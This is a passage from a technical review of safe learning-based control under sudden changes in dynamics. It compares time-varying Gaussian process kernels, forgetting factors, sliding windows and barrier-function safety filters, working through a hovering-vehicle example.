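A method can limit the change indirectly even when it appears to assume almost nothing about it. *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers* (2021) addresses abrupt, unknown failures and requires of the unknown dynamics only local Lipschitz continuity, which means that their slope is limited near any given state. But the proof that the system stays in the safe set also needs assumptions about the estimation error. Right after a failure, that error depends on how much the dynamics have changed, so these assumptions also limit the change.

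### The assumptions that researchers use instead

Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, remark that seeking safety guarantees in advance under arbitrary changes is "an ill-posed problem". They do not prove it, but the two-worlds argument supplies the reason. Researchers therefore restrict the changes they consider, usually with one or more of these assumptions:

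| Assumption | What it excludes | Hovering vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rate of change | Jumps, unless the bound is as large as the jump | d moves by at most 0.001 m/s per step, so it cannot drop to −0.6 at once |
| Known set of regimes | Any failure the designer did not list | d is either 0 or −0.6, so it cannot drop to −0.8 |
| Dwell time, a minimum time between two changes | A second change before the controller has dealt with the first | After a drop, d stays constant for at least ten seconds |
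| Backup controller that is safe in every regime | Changes that need different responses or more power than the machine has | Full climb always works, so d never falls below −1 |

Assuming that the dynamics belong to a known set of regimes allows for sudden jumps, whereas assuming a bounded rate of change does not. AL-Sunni and colleagues make the first assumption by using a finite bank of candidate models. Its weakness is that an unforeseen failure may resemble none of the candidates.

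A dwell-time assumption does not limit the size of the change, so it cannot support a guarantee alone. It also excludes cascades, such as a motor that fails and overloads its neighbour a second later. A backup controller does limit the size of the change indirectly, but it protects the system only once the controller is running.

Holzapfel and colleagues combine dwell time with a backup controller in an algorithm that tunes a quadcopter's controller from one flight to the next. They must also assume that the algorithm detects every relevant change and that the settings in use when the change occurs do not crash the quadcopter in the new regime. This is the requirement that one policy work in both regimes until the controller can tell them apart. They acknowledge that some systems may be unable to meet it.

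### A barrier function that allows for the failure in advance

The filter that holds the vehicle at 0.6 m is designed for a constant worst case, while a filter from Delft University of Technology is designed for a failure that develops over time. Van Hilten (2024) introduced the Delft design in a master's thesis, *Fault Tolerant Control Barrier Functions*, and van Hilten, Li and de Visser (2026) presented it under the same title at the EuroGNC conference.

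The designer first writes a failure function, which describes how the dynamics and the limits on the input would change during a failure. For example, the maximum force of fading brakes might be proportional to a^t, where a = 0.9 means the brakes lose 10 percent of their remaining force every second. The designer then writes a recovery function, an emergency policy that stays within the shrinking limits, such as braking as hard as the brakes still allow.

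The filter then checks what would happen if the failure started now and the recovery function took over. Write ψ for the last function in the chain of barrier functions, the one that contains the input. The condition is

minimum of ψ along the predicted recovery ≥ 0

The recovery function must also ensure that ψ stops decreasing after some time t*, so that the prediction only has to run until then. If the condition holds at the start, the recovery function keeps the system safe through the anticipated failure. A formula for the minimum usually can't be found, so a computer simulates recoveries from many starting states beforehand and stores the results in a table. The filter interpolates between the entries during operation.

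Van Hilten and colleagues first apply the method to a car following another car, modelled as a double integrator in which the input sets the acceleration. If the brakes start at 2 m/s² and fade with a = 0.9, they can remove at most 2/|ln 0.9| ≈ 19 m/s of speed, however long the car brakes. The recovery function therefore works only if the car is at most 19 m/s faster than the one in front. In the simulation, a person with a joystick twice accelerated towards the car in front, and the filter kept the minimum distance both times. But the simulation used a = 1, meaning the brakes did not fade, so it did not test a failure.

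The second test did include a failure. A Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves forward and steers, heads at 0.5 m/s straight for a wall 20 m away. It can turn at up to 0.5 radians per second. When the failure begins, the car gains 2 m/s every second and its maximum turning rate falls by 10 percent per second. In one run, Van Hilten and colleagues started the failure well before the filter had to intervene, and in another they started it after the filter had intervened. The car stayed clear of the wall in both runs.

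The drawback is that the filter keeps the car far from the wall even while nothing is wrong. A healthy car at 0.5 m/s can turn away from the wall within 1 m. If the failure starts just as the car begins to turn, it needs about 7 m with the values from the test. The filter's condition is stricter than avoiding the wall and requires about 9.5 m when the car drives straight at it. Van Hilten and colleagues likewise found that a higher assumed acceleration keeps a healthy car farther from the wall. Changing a between 0.8 and 0.9 made little difference. Below about 0.73, however, the steering fades so fast that a car heading straight for the wall can never complete the quarter turn needed to avoid it, and the recovery function no longer covers every heading.

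The failure in this test begins without warning, but its effects build up gradually. A steering system that loses half its range at once would need a different failure function. The filter also needs the current speed and steering limit as it runs, so something else must measure the damage. Van Hilten and colleagues leave measurement noise and uncertain parameters to future work. The size of the table also limits the method, because it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The Dubins car needed three dimensions, and a full drone model needs many more.

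## What does adding time to the Gaussian process buy?

With time as a second input, the learned function can have different values at the same state at different times, so readings from before and after a change no longer contradict each other. The Gaussian process then needs an assumption about how fast the dynamics change, which determines how much today's reading affects predictions for tomorrow.

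### Similarity in state times similarity in time

The rule usually takes the form of a spatio-temporal kernel, which multiplies two ordinary kernels:

k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = k_S(x, x′) · k_T(t, t′)

Here k_S measures the similarity of two states and k_T the similarity of two moments. If two readings have a similarity of 0.9 in state and 0.5 in time, their covariance is 0.45. The product is small whenever one factor is small, so an old reading carries little information about the present even if it comes from exactly the current state. The formulas for μ and σ² stay the same. A common choice for the second factor is

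k_T(t, t′) = (1 − ε)^(|t − t′|/2)

where t counts steps and ε is a drift rate between 0 and 1.

For the hovering vehicle k_S = 1, so only the time kernel matters. Let ε = 0.0001. Suppose the controller takes a single reading of −0.5 m/s and then its sensor goes silent:

| Age of the reading | k_T | Mean (m/s) | Standard deviation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1 minute | 0.86 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
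| 5 minutes | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.91 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

After half an hour, the model has returned to its initial mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. Without the time kernel, the first row would stay valid forever.

When the sensor works, each reading lowers the time-varying model's variance and each time step adds a little back, so σ settles at 0.07 m/s. In a model without time, σ reaches that value after about 50 readings and then keeps shrinking. Newer readings displace older ones in the time-varying model's mean, so a reading's weight halves every 0.7 seconds, much faster than its correlation with the present fades.

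Now the push drops from 0 to −0.6. Each new reading closes about 2 percent of the gap between the mean and the new value. With β = 2, the band contains −0.6 again after about 73 readings, or 1.5 seconds. The model without time, which had only 100 old readings to outweigh, needed 70 seconds. But a vehicle whose filter uses the faster band rests at 0.14 m and hits the floor about a third of a second after the drop.

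The band does not widen during this time, because the time kernel widens it when data are old, not when they are surprising.

### A function that is partly redrawn at every step

The same kernel follows from a simple model of drift. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use it for a program that repeatedly chooses an option x and receives a noisy reward, while the reward function changes:

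f₁(x) = g₁(x)

f_(t+1)(x) = √(1 − ε) f_t(x) + √ε g_(t+1)(x)

The functions g are independent random draws from the same Gaussian process. When ε is small, the reward function keeps most of its old shape at every step and mixes in a small amount of a new one. It never changes if ε = 0 and becomes an unrelated function at every step if ε = 1. The square roots keep the variance constant, since (1 − ε) + ε = 1. Each step also multiplies the correlation with the past by √(1 − ε), which produces the time kernel above.

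For the vehicle, ε = 0.0001 means that the push typically changes by 0.01 m/s per step. A drop of 0.6 m/s in one step is 60 standard deviations, so its probability under the model is practically zero.

Bogunovic and colleagues compare two algorithms. Both choose the option with the largest μ + √β σ, so they favour options with a high predicted value or high uncertainty. One ignores drift but deletes all its data and restarts every N steps. The other never restarts and uses the time kernel to discount old readings smoothly.

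The measure of success is regret, the difference between the best reward available at a step and the reward the program received, summed over all steps. When the function is fixed, a good algorithm's average regret per step tends to zero. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under steady drift, because for a fixed ε, any algorithm's expected regret over T steps grows at least in proportion to Tε. At each step there is some chance that the peak moves and changes height by an amount proportional to ε, and no algorithm can know this in advance. The result holds even if the program sees the whole reward function after each choice.

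Upper limits on the average regret depend on the kernel k_S. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, and for long runs, the limit shrinks with ε as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- ε^(1/8) for the algorithm with periodic resets
- ε^(1/6) for smooth discounting
- ε^(1/4) for smooth discounting in a newer analysis, by Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*

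The drift rate has to fall by a factor of 256, 64 or 16 respectively to halve the limit. The limit for resets is weaker because the algorithm uses formulas for a fixed function between resets, even though the function drifts. Its regret also rises just after each reset, when it has no data.

Bogunovic and colleagues also tested the algorithms on real measurements. In one test, each algorithm switched on one of 46 temperature sensors every ten minutes, aiming to pick the warmest. The algorithm that ignored time did well at first but ended up barely better than random choice, and smooth discounting did best. In another test, the aim was to find the fastest traffic along a Californian highway. When sensors that had reported high speeds suddenly reported low ones, both algorithms incurred large regret, but smooth discounting recovered sooner. Bogunovic and colleagues conclude that their model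 is "primarily suited to handling steady changes" and suggest adding change-point detection for sudden ones.

The model also assumes a value for the drift rate, ε. In simulations by Bogunovic and colleagues, setting ε too high raised regret only slowly, but setting it far too low raised regret substantially. Mandl and Kekkonen's analysis also assumes that ε is known and constant, and they call removing this assumption an important open direction.

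*Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Unknown Prior* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) relaxes the assumption of a known prior by starting with several candidate models, which may have different drift rates. The algorithm discards a candidate once its accumulated prediction errors become too large. One of the candidates must be correct for the whole run, and a discarded candidate never returns.

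### Why a regret bound is not a safety bound

A safety guarantee has to hold at every step, but a regret bound limits only the total, so it allows rare disasters. At 50 steps a second, an hour has 180,000 steps. If a crash adds as much regret as 100 steps of the worst possible performance, one crash per hour raises the average regret by less than a thousandth of the worst per-step regret.

Mandl and Kekkonen's proof uses this difference. Earlier proofs required the confidence band to hold at all steps together, which forces β to grow with the length of the run. Mandl and Kekkonen keep β constant by requiring the band to hold at each step separately with probability 1 − δ and adding the loss from failures to the regret. To balance the terms for the squared exponential kernel, they let δ shrink as ε^(1/4), which is 0.1 when ε = 0.0001, so the band can fail at up to one step in ten. That is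 acceptable when a failure loses at most the difference between the best and the worst reward, but for the hovering vehicle it would allow five failures a second.

Minimising regret and ensuring safety also call for opposite responses to uncertainty. An algorithm that minimises regret tries an uncertain option because it might be excellent, and the algorithm by Ziomek and colleagues even uses the highest upper bound among the remaining candidate models. A safety filter has to use the lowest lower bound, because the uncertain option might be dangerous.

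### An algorithm that can withdraw its certificates

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska et al., 2024) proves a safety theorem for functions that change with time. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, extends SafeOpt, which tunes a machine by trying only settings it can certify as safe. Unlike SafeOpt, TVSafeOpt can withdraw certification from the settings that were certified at the start.

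Each setting x has an unknown reward and an unknown constraint value c(x, t), which must not be negative. The designer supplies a limit L(t) on how far any constraint value can move in one step:

|c(x, t + 1) − c(x, t)| ≤ L(t), for every x

A second limit, L_x, bounds how much the constraint values of two settings can differ per unit of distance between them. The designer must also provide at least one setting that is safe at the start and, as in the confidence bound without time, a cap B on the norm of the unknown functions.

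Suppose L = 0.02 and L_x = 2, and the algorithm knows from the previous step that the constraint value of a certified setting lies between 0.30 and 0.50. One round then works like this:

1. *Widen the old interval by L on both sides.* The value may have moved since the last step, so the interval becomes [0.28, 0.52].
2. *Intersect it with the current band μ ± √β σ.* If the band is [0.33, 0.60], the result is [0.33, 0.52]. Call its lower end l.
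3. *Build the new certified set.* A setting x′ qualifies if some setting x from the previous certified set has l(x) − L_x · (distance from x to x′) − L(t) ≥ 0. The original setting qualifies with 0.33 − 0.02 = 0.31. A setting 0.1 away qualifies with 0.11, even if the machine has never tried it. A setting 0.2 away reaches only −0.09, so it loses any certificate it had unless another certified setting supports it.
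4. *Stop if the certified set is empty.* Otherwise, the algorithm looks at the certified settings that might be the best or might help to enlarge the set, and tries the most uncertain of them.

With several constraints, a setting has to qualify for each of them.

The safety theorem uses the scaling factor

√β = B + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

where R measures the size of the noise and γ is the most information that the readings so far could contain about the unknown functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting then satisfies every constraint at every time.

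The proof follows the steps of the algorithm. With this β, the bands contain the true values at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. If an interval contained the true value at the last step, the widened interval contains the new one, because the value moved by at most L. The intersection of the widened interval and the band therefore also contains the new value, so l is a true lower bound. Subtracting L_x times the distance covers the difference between neighbouring settings, and subtracting L(t) covers the change before the next step.

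Two earlier safe algorithms with similar kernels needed a known safe setting at every moment. TVSafeOpt needs one only at the start, because it uses L(t) to extend safety certificates from one moment to the next.

### Tests on a moving disc and on gas compressors

In a synthetic test on a 100 by 100 grid of settings, the safe settings lie inside a disc that slides back and forth once every 50 steps. SafeOpt still certified the starting point as safe at steps 30 and 170, when it was outside the disc. Li and colleagues also ran ETSafeOpt, the algorithm by Holzapfel and colleagues that restarts from a backup when readings contradict its model. It detected that the point was unsafe at step 30 but not at step 170, because gradual movement does not reliably trigger a restart. TVSafeOpt withdrew the certificate both times.

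A more realistic simulation has three gas compressors that work in parallel and wear out at different rates. The program divides a changing demand among them to minimize power use while keeping them within their operating limits. The baseline is a common engineering method that approximates the limits with straight lines. ETSafeOpt could not be included in the comparison because the changes triggered it so often that it soon had no certified settings left.

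| Test and baseline | Algorithm | Unsafe settings certified | Share of the safe region covered | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc, compared with SafeOpt | ETSafeOpt | −84.4% | −30.9% | −73.6% |
| | TVSafeOpt | −99.99% | −21.0% | −66.9% |
| Compressors, compared with straight-line method | SafeOpt | −89.2% | −35.7% | +95.8% |
| | TVSafeOpt | −96.8% | −61.0% | +178.3% |

These are averages over five runs for the disc and ten for the compressors. On the disc, TVSafeOpt almost eliminated false certificates and found better settings than SafeOpt, which kept relying on outdated data. On the compressors, TVSafeOpt was the safest method but had the highest regret, nearly three times the baseline's.

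TVSafeOpt still certified some unsafe compressor settings. If the theorem's assumptions held, this should happen in at most a fraction δ of runs, so the simulation probably violated at least one of them. The disc test shows how well the algorithm follows drift, but it contains no jump, because the disc moves at most 0.063 units per step, about a sixteenth of its radius.

### The theorem and a sudden drop

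Suppose a regime change can lower a constraint value by 0.6 in one step. The theorem then applies only if L(t) ≥ 0.6 at that step.

This is manageable if the designer knows when the change will come, as when a crane operator decides when to release a load. L(t) can then be 0.6 at that step and 0.02 at all others. Just before the release, any setting whose lower bound is under 0.6, such as the one with l = 0.33 in the example, loses its certificate unless a certified neighbour has enough margin to cover it. Afterwards the certified set can grow again from the settings that are still certified.

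A motor fails without notice, so L has to be 0.6 at every step. The algorithm then permanently rejects any setting that it cannot show to have a margin of 0.6. Old intervals also become almost useless, because each one grows by 1.2 at every step before the algorithm intersects it with the new band.

If no setting has a lower bound of at least 0.6, the certified set becomes empty and the algorithm stops. It can't restart by itself, because each new certificate depends on a setting from the previous certified set. Stopping the algorithm also doesn't make the machine safe, because a vehicle in the air still needs some input.

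We can make the same subtraction in the hovering vehicle's filter. With a band of ±0.1 m/s and L = 0.6, the filter requires u − 0.1 − 0.6 ≥ −h, and the vehicle rests at 0.7 m in still air. With the fixed assumption d ≥ −0.6, it rested at 0.6 m. The limit L(t) therefore protects against an unannounced jump no better than assuming a fixed worst case does.

Large values of L also undermine Li and colleagues' second theorem, which concerns performance. The theorem guarantees that once the functions stop changing, TVSafeOpt finds a setting almost as good as the best one in a certain region. The region contains only settings that the algorithm could reach while keeping a margin larger than the sum of all the limits L(t). With L = 0.6 over 1,000 steps, the sum is 600, and hardly any real problem has settings with that much margin. Li and colleagues expect the sum to be reasonably small when a system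 moves slowly to its new state.

Suppose the designer chooses L = 0.02 and the jump still occurs. A setting with a constraint value of 0.55 and a lower bound of 0.50 sees its true value drop to −0.05. The new interval has to lie inside the old one widened by 0.02, so its lower end can fall by at most 0.02 per step. The setting therefore keeps its certificate for at least 24 more steps, however clearly the new readings show the drop. A Gaussian process on its own could respond faster.

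The one exception is when the new band lies entirely below the widened old interval, so no interval remains. This would prove that an assumption had failed, just as an empty parameter set does. The published algorithm checks for an empty certified set but doesn't specify what to do if the interval is empty.

### Can the kernel replace the limit on change?

L(t) and L_x are hard to estimate, so Li and colleagues also describe a practical version that certifies every setting whose lower confidence bound is not negative, without adding a margin. If the band comes from the Gaussian process alone, the assumption about the speed of change lies entirely in the kernel and the norm cap B.

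This does not avoid the problem of jumps. For the hovering vehicle, the squared norm that belongs to the time kernel is

‖d‖² = d₁² + Σ (d_(t+1) − √(1 − ε) d_t)² / ε

A drop from 0 to −0.6 in one step contributes 0.36/ε. With ε = 0.0001, that is 3,600, so B must be at least 60. The scaling factor is at least B, and σ is about 0.07 m/s, so the band extends more than 4 m/s on each side of the mean. The vehicle would have to stay more than 4 m above the floor.

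A larger ε lowers B but raises σ. To cover the drop, B must be at least 0.6/√ε. The standard deviation σ for the next step is at least √ε, because every step adds a variance of ε. The product Bσ is therefore at least 0.6 for any ε, so any band that allows for the drop extends at least 0.6 m/s below the mean. This is the same minimum margin that L(t) gives.

With a smoother time kernel, the required norm is even larger. In the disc test, Li and colleagues used a squared exponential kernel for time. Its functions change smoothly, so no function with a true jump in continuous time has a finite norm under it.

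### Safe algorithms from 2025 and 2026

One way to allow for faster changes is to let the kernel become rougher at certain times. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) does this for groups of machines, such as vehicles in a platoon, that tune their controllers at the same time. Each vehicle has access only to its neighbours' settings, so when a vehicle further away changes its settings, the result looks like a function that changes with time.

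Tokmak and colleagues use a time kernel that adds a smooth part and a rough part, with a weight that makes the rough part strongest halfway through the run. They chose that moment because the vehicles begin with cautious trials, explore most in the middle, and end close to their final settings. The kernel therefore suits abrupt changes whose approximate timing the designer can predict, unlike that of a motor failure. The confidence bound also requires a known upper bound on the norm that holds for all vehicles and times. They tested the method in simulation.

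*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adapts SafeOpt to change points and gradual drift, with medical treatment as an application. The user specifies a target rate of violations. This is a weaker goal than TVSafeOpt's because it allows violations up to that rate.

There are still few safe applications to changing machines. The survey *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) includes two among its examples. One is the quadcopter work by Holzapfel and colleagues. In the other, König and colleagues use the kernel from Bogunovic and colleagues to tune a simulated rotary drive whose damping changes linearly, the kind of steady drift that the kernel describes.

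The survey recommends building time into the kernel when the designer has reliable knowledge of how the system changes. Otherwise, a program can leave time out of the Gaussian process and delete old data, either with a sliding window or with resets. For example, the method in *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2022) deletes all its data when a new reading deviates too far from the prediction. Such methods need no model of the drift, but the survey notes that they depend more heavily on knowing how the function varies from one setting to another.

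## How fast should a safety model forget old data?

The designer of a controller that deletes old data has to decide how many readings to keep. With a short memory, the estimate follows a regime change quickly but is noisy. A long memory averages out the noise but also keeps readings from a regime that has ended.

### Three ways to discard old readings

Exponential forgetting multiplies the weight of every old reading by a forgetting factor λ, a number slightly below 1, whenever a new reading arrives. For a constant such as the push d on the hovering vehicle, the estimate m becomes

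m_new = λ m_old + (1 − λ) y

where y is the new reading. Relative to the newest reading, the weights are 1, λ, λ² and so on. They add up to 1/(1 − λ), the effective memory, which is 50 readings for λ = 0.98 and 10 for λ = 0.9. The time kernel with ε = 0.0001 has nearly the same effect on the vehicle as λ = 0.98.

A sliding window keeps the last w readings at full weight and deletes the rest. It reduces noise as much as exponential forgetting does if w = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), which is 99 readings for λ = 0.98 and 19 for λ = 0.9.

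A periodic reset deletes all readings every H steps. If a change comes at a random moment, readings from before the change stay for H/2 steps on average, and for H steps at worst. An alarm can trigger the reset instead, but the controller has to detect the change first.

### The trade-off for the hovering vehicle

When d drops from 0 to −0.6, the readings from the old regime still carry a weight of λⁿ after n new readings. Leaving noise aside, the estimate is therefore 0.6λⁿ too high. With λ = 0.98, it comes within 0.1 m/s of the truth after about 89 readings, or 1.8 seconds. With λ = 0.9, it needs about 17 readings, or 0.34 seconds.

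The faster estimate is noisier. The standard deviation of an estimate is 0.5 √((1 − λ)/(1 + λ)), which is 0.05 m/s for λ = 0.98 and 0.11 m/s for λ = 0.9. With the 0.1 m/s margin the filter has used so far, noise alone puts the true push below the filter's lower bound 19 percent of the time for λ = 0.9 and 2 percent of the time for λ = 0.98. With λ = 0.9 and this margin, a vehicle would touch the floor about twice a minute in still air.

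A shorter memory therefore needs a wider margin. The table uses a margin of two standard deviations, and its last column leaves out noise.

| Memory | Time to come within 0.1 m/s | Resting height in still air | After the drop to −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.98 | 1.8 s | 10 cm | Hits the floor after 0.2 s |
| Window of 99 readings | 1.7 s | 10 cm | Hits the floor after 0.2 s |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.34 s | 23 cm | Sinks to 15 cm, then recovers |
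| Window of 19 readings | 0.32 s | 23 cm | Sinks to 13 cm, then recovers |

With λ = 0.98 and its margin of 0.1 m/s, the vehicle would have had to start nearly 60 cm above the floor to survive. With λ = 0.9 it survives from 23 cm, well below the 60 cm where it rests if the filter assumes d ≥ −0.6 from the start. But the vehicle is an easy case, because the controller measures its only unknown directly, 50 times a second. The margin of two standard deviations is also unproven.

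Recovery can take much longer when several unknowns interact. *A Numerical Investigation of Indirect Adaptive Predictive Control with Structure-Informed Nonlinear Regressors* (Nguyen, 2026) simulated a controller that fits the coefficients of a small model while it follows a target. After 50 seconds, the effect of the input on the system fell by a third. In a run without noise, a controller with λ = 0.99 needed 5.8 seconds to bring its tracking error back within a set tolerance and keep it there for two seconds.

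With noise, none of the four controllers with learned models recovered within ten seconds in any of its 40 runs. A controller given the true coefficients recovered within 0.3 seconds every time. Forgetting did help later. Between 40 and 50 seconds after the change, the median tracking error was 0.024 with λ = 0.99 and 0.072 without forgetting.

Nguyen also tested a variable forgetting factor, which lowers λ only when recent prediction errors are large. In the runs without noise, it began to forget old data 0.2 seconds after the abrupt change. When the same change was spread gradually over 40 seconds, it took 25 seconds to react, and constant forgetting tracked the target better.

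### An error bound with a term for stale data

The usual confidence bound βσ does not cover the error from old readings. Iten and colleagues add a term for it, which they adapt from Zhou and Shroff (2021), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*. With high probability,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) + ξV

Here f is the present dynamics, and μ and σ come from a Gaussian process fitted only to the retained data. V is the total change in the dynamics over the period that these data cover:

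V = Σ ‖f_(i+1) − f_i‖

The norm is the one that the kernel defines, so the drop on the hovering vehicle contributes 0.6. In Zhou and Shroff's version, which counts single readings, the coefficient is

ξ = √(2N(1 + s²)γ) / s²

- N is the number of retained readings. The proof adds up the influence of every stale reading on the prediction, and more readings allow a larger sum.
- γ is the information measure from TVSafeOpt's scaling factor, here for N readings. It is larger for more flexible kernels, which give the proof less control over how a stale reading affects predictions elsewhere.
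- s² is the noise variance that the model assumes. When it is small, the model fits every reading more closely, including the stale ones.

Iten and colleagues use slightly different constants and count whole trial runs.

After a single jump, V stays at 0.6 until the last reading from the old regime leaves the window, and then falls to zero at once. The actual error shrinks gradually as new readings replace old ones, but the bound does not reflect this. The extra term lasts about two seconds with a window of 99 readings, or until the next reset if resets are periodic.

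The term is also far too large for a safety filter. For the hovering vehicle, ξ is about 109 with a window of 99 readings, so the drop adds 65 m/s to the bound. With 19 readings it adds 24 m/s. But stale readings can shift this vehicle's estimate by at most 0.6 m/s. ξ is so large because the proof must hold for every kernel and every arrangement of measured points.

Even if the coefficient were tight, the bound would be hard to use in practice, because the controller does not know V without knowing that a jump has happened and how large it was. A designer who wants the bound to hold through an unannounced jump has to include the term at all times, as with the limit L(t) in TVSafeOpt.

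### A window chosen for performance

Iten and colleagues use the bound to prove a limit on regret, which they measure against the best policy for each run. If p is the number of retained runs, N the total number of runs and P the total change over all of them, the regret grows at most in proportion to

N √(γ³/p) + γ p^(3/2) P

leaving out logarithms and the length of a run. The first term is the cost of learning from few data and falls as p increases. The second is the cost of stale data and rises with p.

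Zhou and Shroff balance similar terms for a program that takes one reading per step. Their best window for T steps is about √(T/P) readings, where P is the total size of the changes, apart from constants and a slowly growing factor. For an hour-long flight of the hovering vehicle with one drop of 0.6 m/s, this gives about 550 readings, or 11 seconds. If the flight is 100 times as long with the same single drop, the window is ten times as long, because the loss from one slow recovery is a smaller share of the total. The formula does not include the vehicle's distance from the floor.

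Zhou and Shroff point out that a limit P on the total change allows abrupt jumps as well as slow drift. The average regret tends to zero if P grows slowly enough. *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* notes that if the total change grows in proportion to time, so does the best possible regret. This agrees with the lower bound that Bogunovic and colleagues proved for steady drift.

Iten and colleagues propose two algorithms that plan with a bonus for uncertainty. This bonus is largest right after a reset, when a safety filter would have to be most cautious. Their theorem also assumes that the dynamics change only between runs, although they expect that they can extend it.

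Besides testing the pendulum and the radio-controlled car, they weakened the actuators of simulated walking and running robots, using groups of neural networks instead of Gaussian processes. Before the change, all the algorithms performed about equally well. After it, the versions with resets or sliding windows lost much less reward than the version that kept all its data. However, the memories were long. For one two-legged robot, the window held about 1,200 runs, so the old data took that many runs to disappear.

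The timing of the car test was also favourable. The throttle began to fade after run 14 and fell to a quarter of its strength within three runs. The algorithm emptied its memory every 15 runs, so it deleted all the data collected at full throttle strength just as the change began. If the throttle had begun to fade right after a reset, the outdated data would have stayed for about 14 more runs.

### Safety filters that forget

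*Real-Time Adaptive Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes in High-Order Uncertain Models* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) combines exponential forgetting with a barrier filter for a robot arm. Its Gaussian process is sparse, meaning it summarises the data with a few representative points, here 20 for 200 readings. Each new reading replaces the oldest one, and a forgetting factor gives the remaining older readings less weight. The program adds a representative point when the existing ones describe the data poorly and removes the least useful one.

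The filter then applies the usual worst-case barrier condition. Zhang and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem for the probability that the band μ ± βσ is correct, but that theorem is about a time-invariant function of the state and input. They do not prove that it still applies when μ and σ come from a sparse model with discounted data. The proof therefore does not cover the changing conditions for which they added the forgetting factor.

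In simulation, the arm first moved along one axis and then switched to another, for which the model had no data. The mean squared prediction error was 0.59 for the new method, 0.81 for another online method and 1.48 for a sparse model without forgetting. In a second test, with a moving obstacle, the arm often entered the unsafe region under the other online method but stayed out of it under the new one. The new method did better partly because each update took 6 milliseconds instead of 87. In a test on a real arm, it kept the arm at least 7 cm from the unsafe region. The arm's own dynamics did not change in any of these tests.

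Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, delete data to keep computation fast. Their model always contains the same number of readings, 100 in the tests. Half serve predictions near the current state, and the other half preserve knowledge of other states. When a new reading arrives, the program takes the reading in the first group that contributes least to the current prediction and moves it to the second group. It then deletes the reading in the second group most strongly correlated with the rest of the data.

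Neither rule considers a reading's age. A reading from a state that the machine rarely visits can stay in the model indefinitely, and when the machine returns there after a regime change, the filter uses outdated data. *Learning robot inverse dynamics using sparse online Gaussian process with forgetting mechanism* (2022) proposes a method that sometimes deletes the oldest point and sometimes the least informative one, with a single setting that controls how often it does each.

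Gutierrez and Hoagg prove that the state stays in the safe set for as long as the trajectory exists. The proof assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics depends only on the state, that its norm has a known upper bound, and that the measurement noise is bounded. Their error bound holds for any selection of readings from the same function, so deleting data cannot invalidate it, although a change in the function can. The theorem also sets no limit on the input, so the filter can always find a strong enough correction.

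Their scaling factor for σ shows a further problem with conflicting data:

B = √( b² + p − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y )

Here b is the cap on the norm, p the number of readings and ρ the limit on the noise. The last term grows when the readings are hard to fit with one smooth function, so mixing readings from two regimes makes the band narrower. This narrowing is correct for a fixed function, because readings that already use up much of the allowed noise and complexity leave less room for error. After a regime change, however, the filter uses a narrower band when it should use a wider one.

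Gutierrez and Hoagg tested the method in two simulations with fixed dynamics, one of a pendulum and one of a wheeled robot among obstacles. Both systems met all their constraints. Without updates to its wide initial error bound, the filter intervened constantly and the robot no longer reached its targets.

A third filter forgets old prediction errors. Liao and Yang (2026), in *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, estimate the size of these errors with λ = 0.99 and widen the safety margin when they grow. In an ordinary Gaussian process, surprising readings would not widen the margin. But at 20 steps a second the filter's effective memory is five seconds, so the margin widens gradually after a jump.

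Liao and Yang prove that their estimate converges to the truth only for constant error statistics and λ = 1 (no forgetting). Their formula for the best λ assumes smooth change at a limited rate. They also bound the probability of violating the barrier condition at about 2 percent per step. Over 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, this bound adds up to 100 percent, although Liao and Yang expect the true risk to be much lower.

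Their simulations came closer to a regime change than those of the other two filters. A 45-tonne mining truck made a double lane change on a road whose grip varied irregularly. With their filter, the truck's sideslip angle, the angle between where it points and where it moves, peaked at 1.1 degrees, below the limit of 8.6. With a standard barrier filter that ignored uncertainty, the angle reached 20.5 degrees.

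### Too few readings to find a safe input

Forgetting also widens the proven confidence bound, because σ grows as the number of readings falls. Just after a reset, the hovering vehicle's model has no data, so with the proven β the band extends about 4 m/s on each side. No input between −1 and 1 m/s then satisfies the worst-case condition unless the vehicle is at least 3 m above the floor. Near the floor, full climb satisfies the condition only after about four readings. The filter then keeps commanding a climb until the band narrows, and the vehicle rises from 10 cm to about 35 cm after every reset, even in still air.

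Sliding windows avoid these jumps but need a larger β, because a new window begins at every step and the bound has to hold for all of them together. If the bound is to hold with 99 percent probability throughout an hour's flight in still air, the margin is about 0.37 m/s for a window of 99 readings and 0.81 m/s for a window of 19. With the shorter window, the vehicle rests at 81 cm, higher than if the filter had assumed d ≥ −0.6. Neither margin has been proven to hold just after a drop, when the window contains readings from both regimes.

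When no input satisfies the barrier condition, the filter still has to output something. Liao and Yang add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate it at a penalty. The optimisation problem then always has a solution, but the solution may be unsafe. A filter could also command a backup action, such as full climb, if the designer knows that this action is safe in every regime.

### Forgetting while the system sits still

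A machine that keeps repeating the same action collects new readings but may learn nothing new about its other actions. Suppose the motor's effectiveness is unknown too, so that

h' = bu + d

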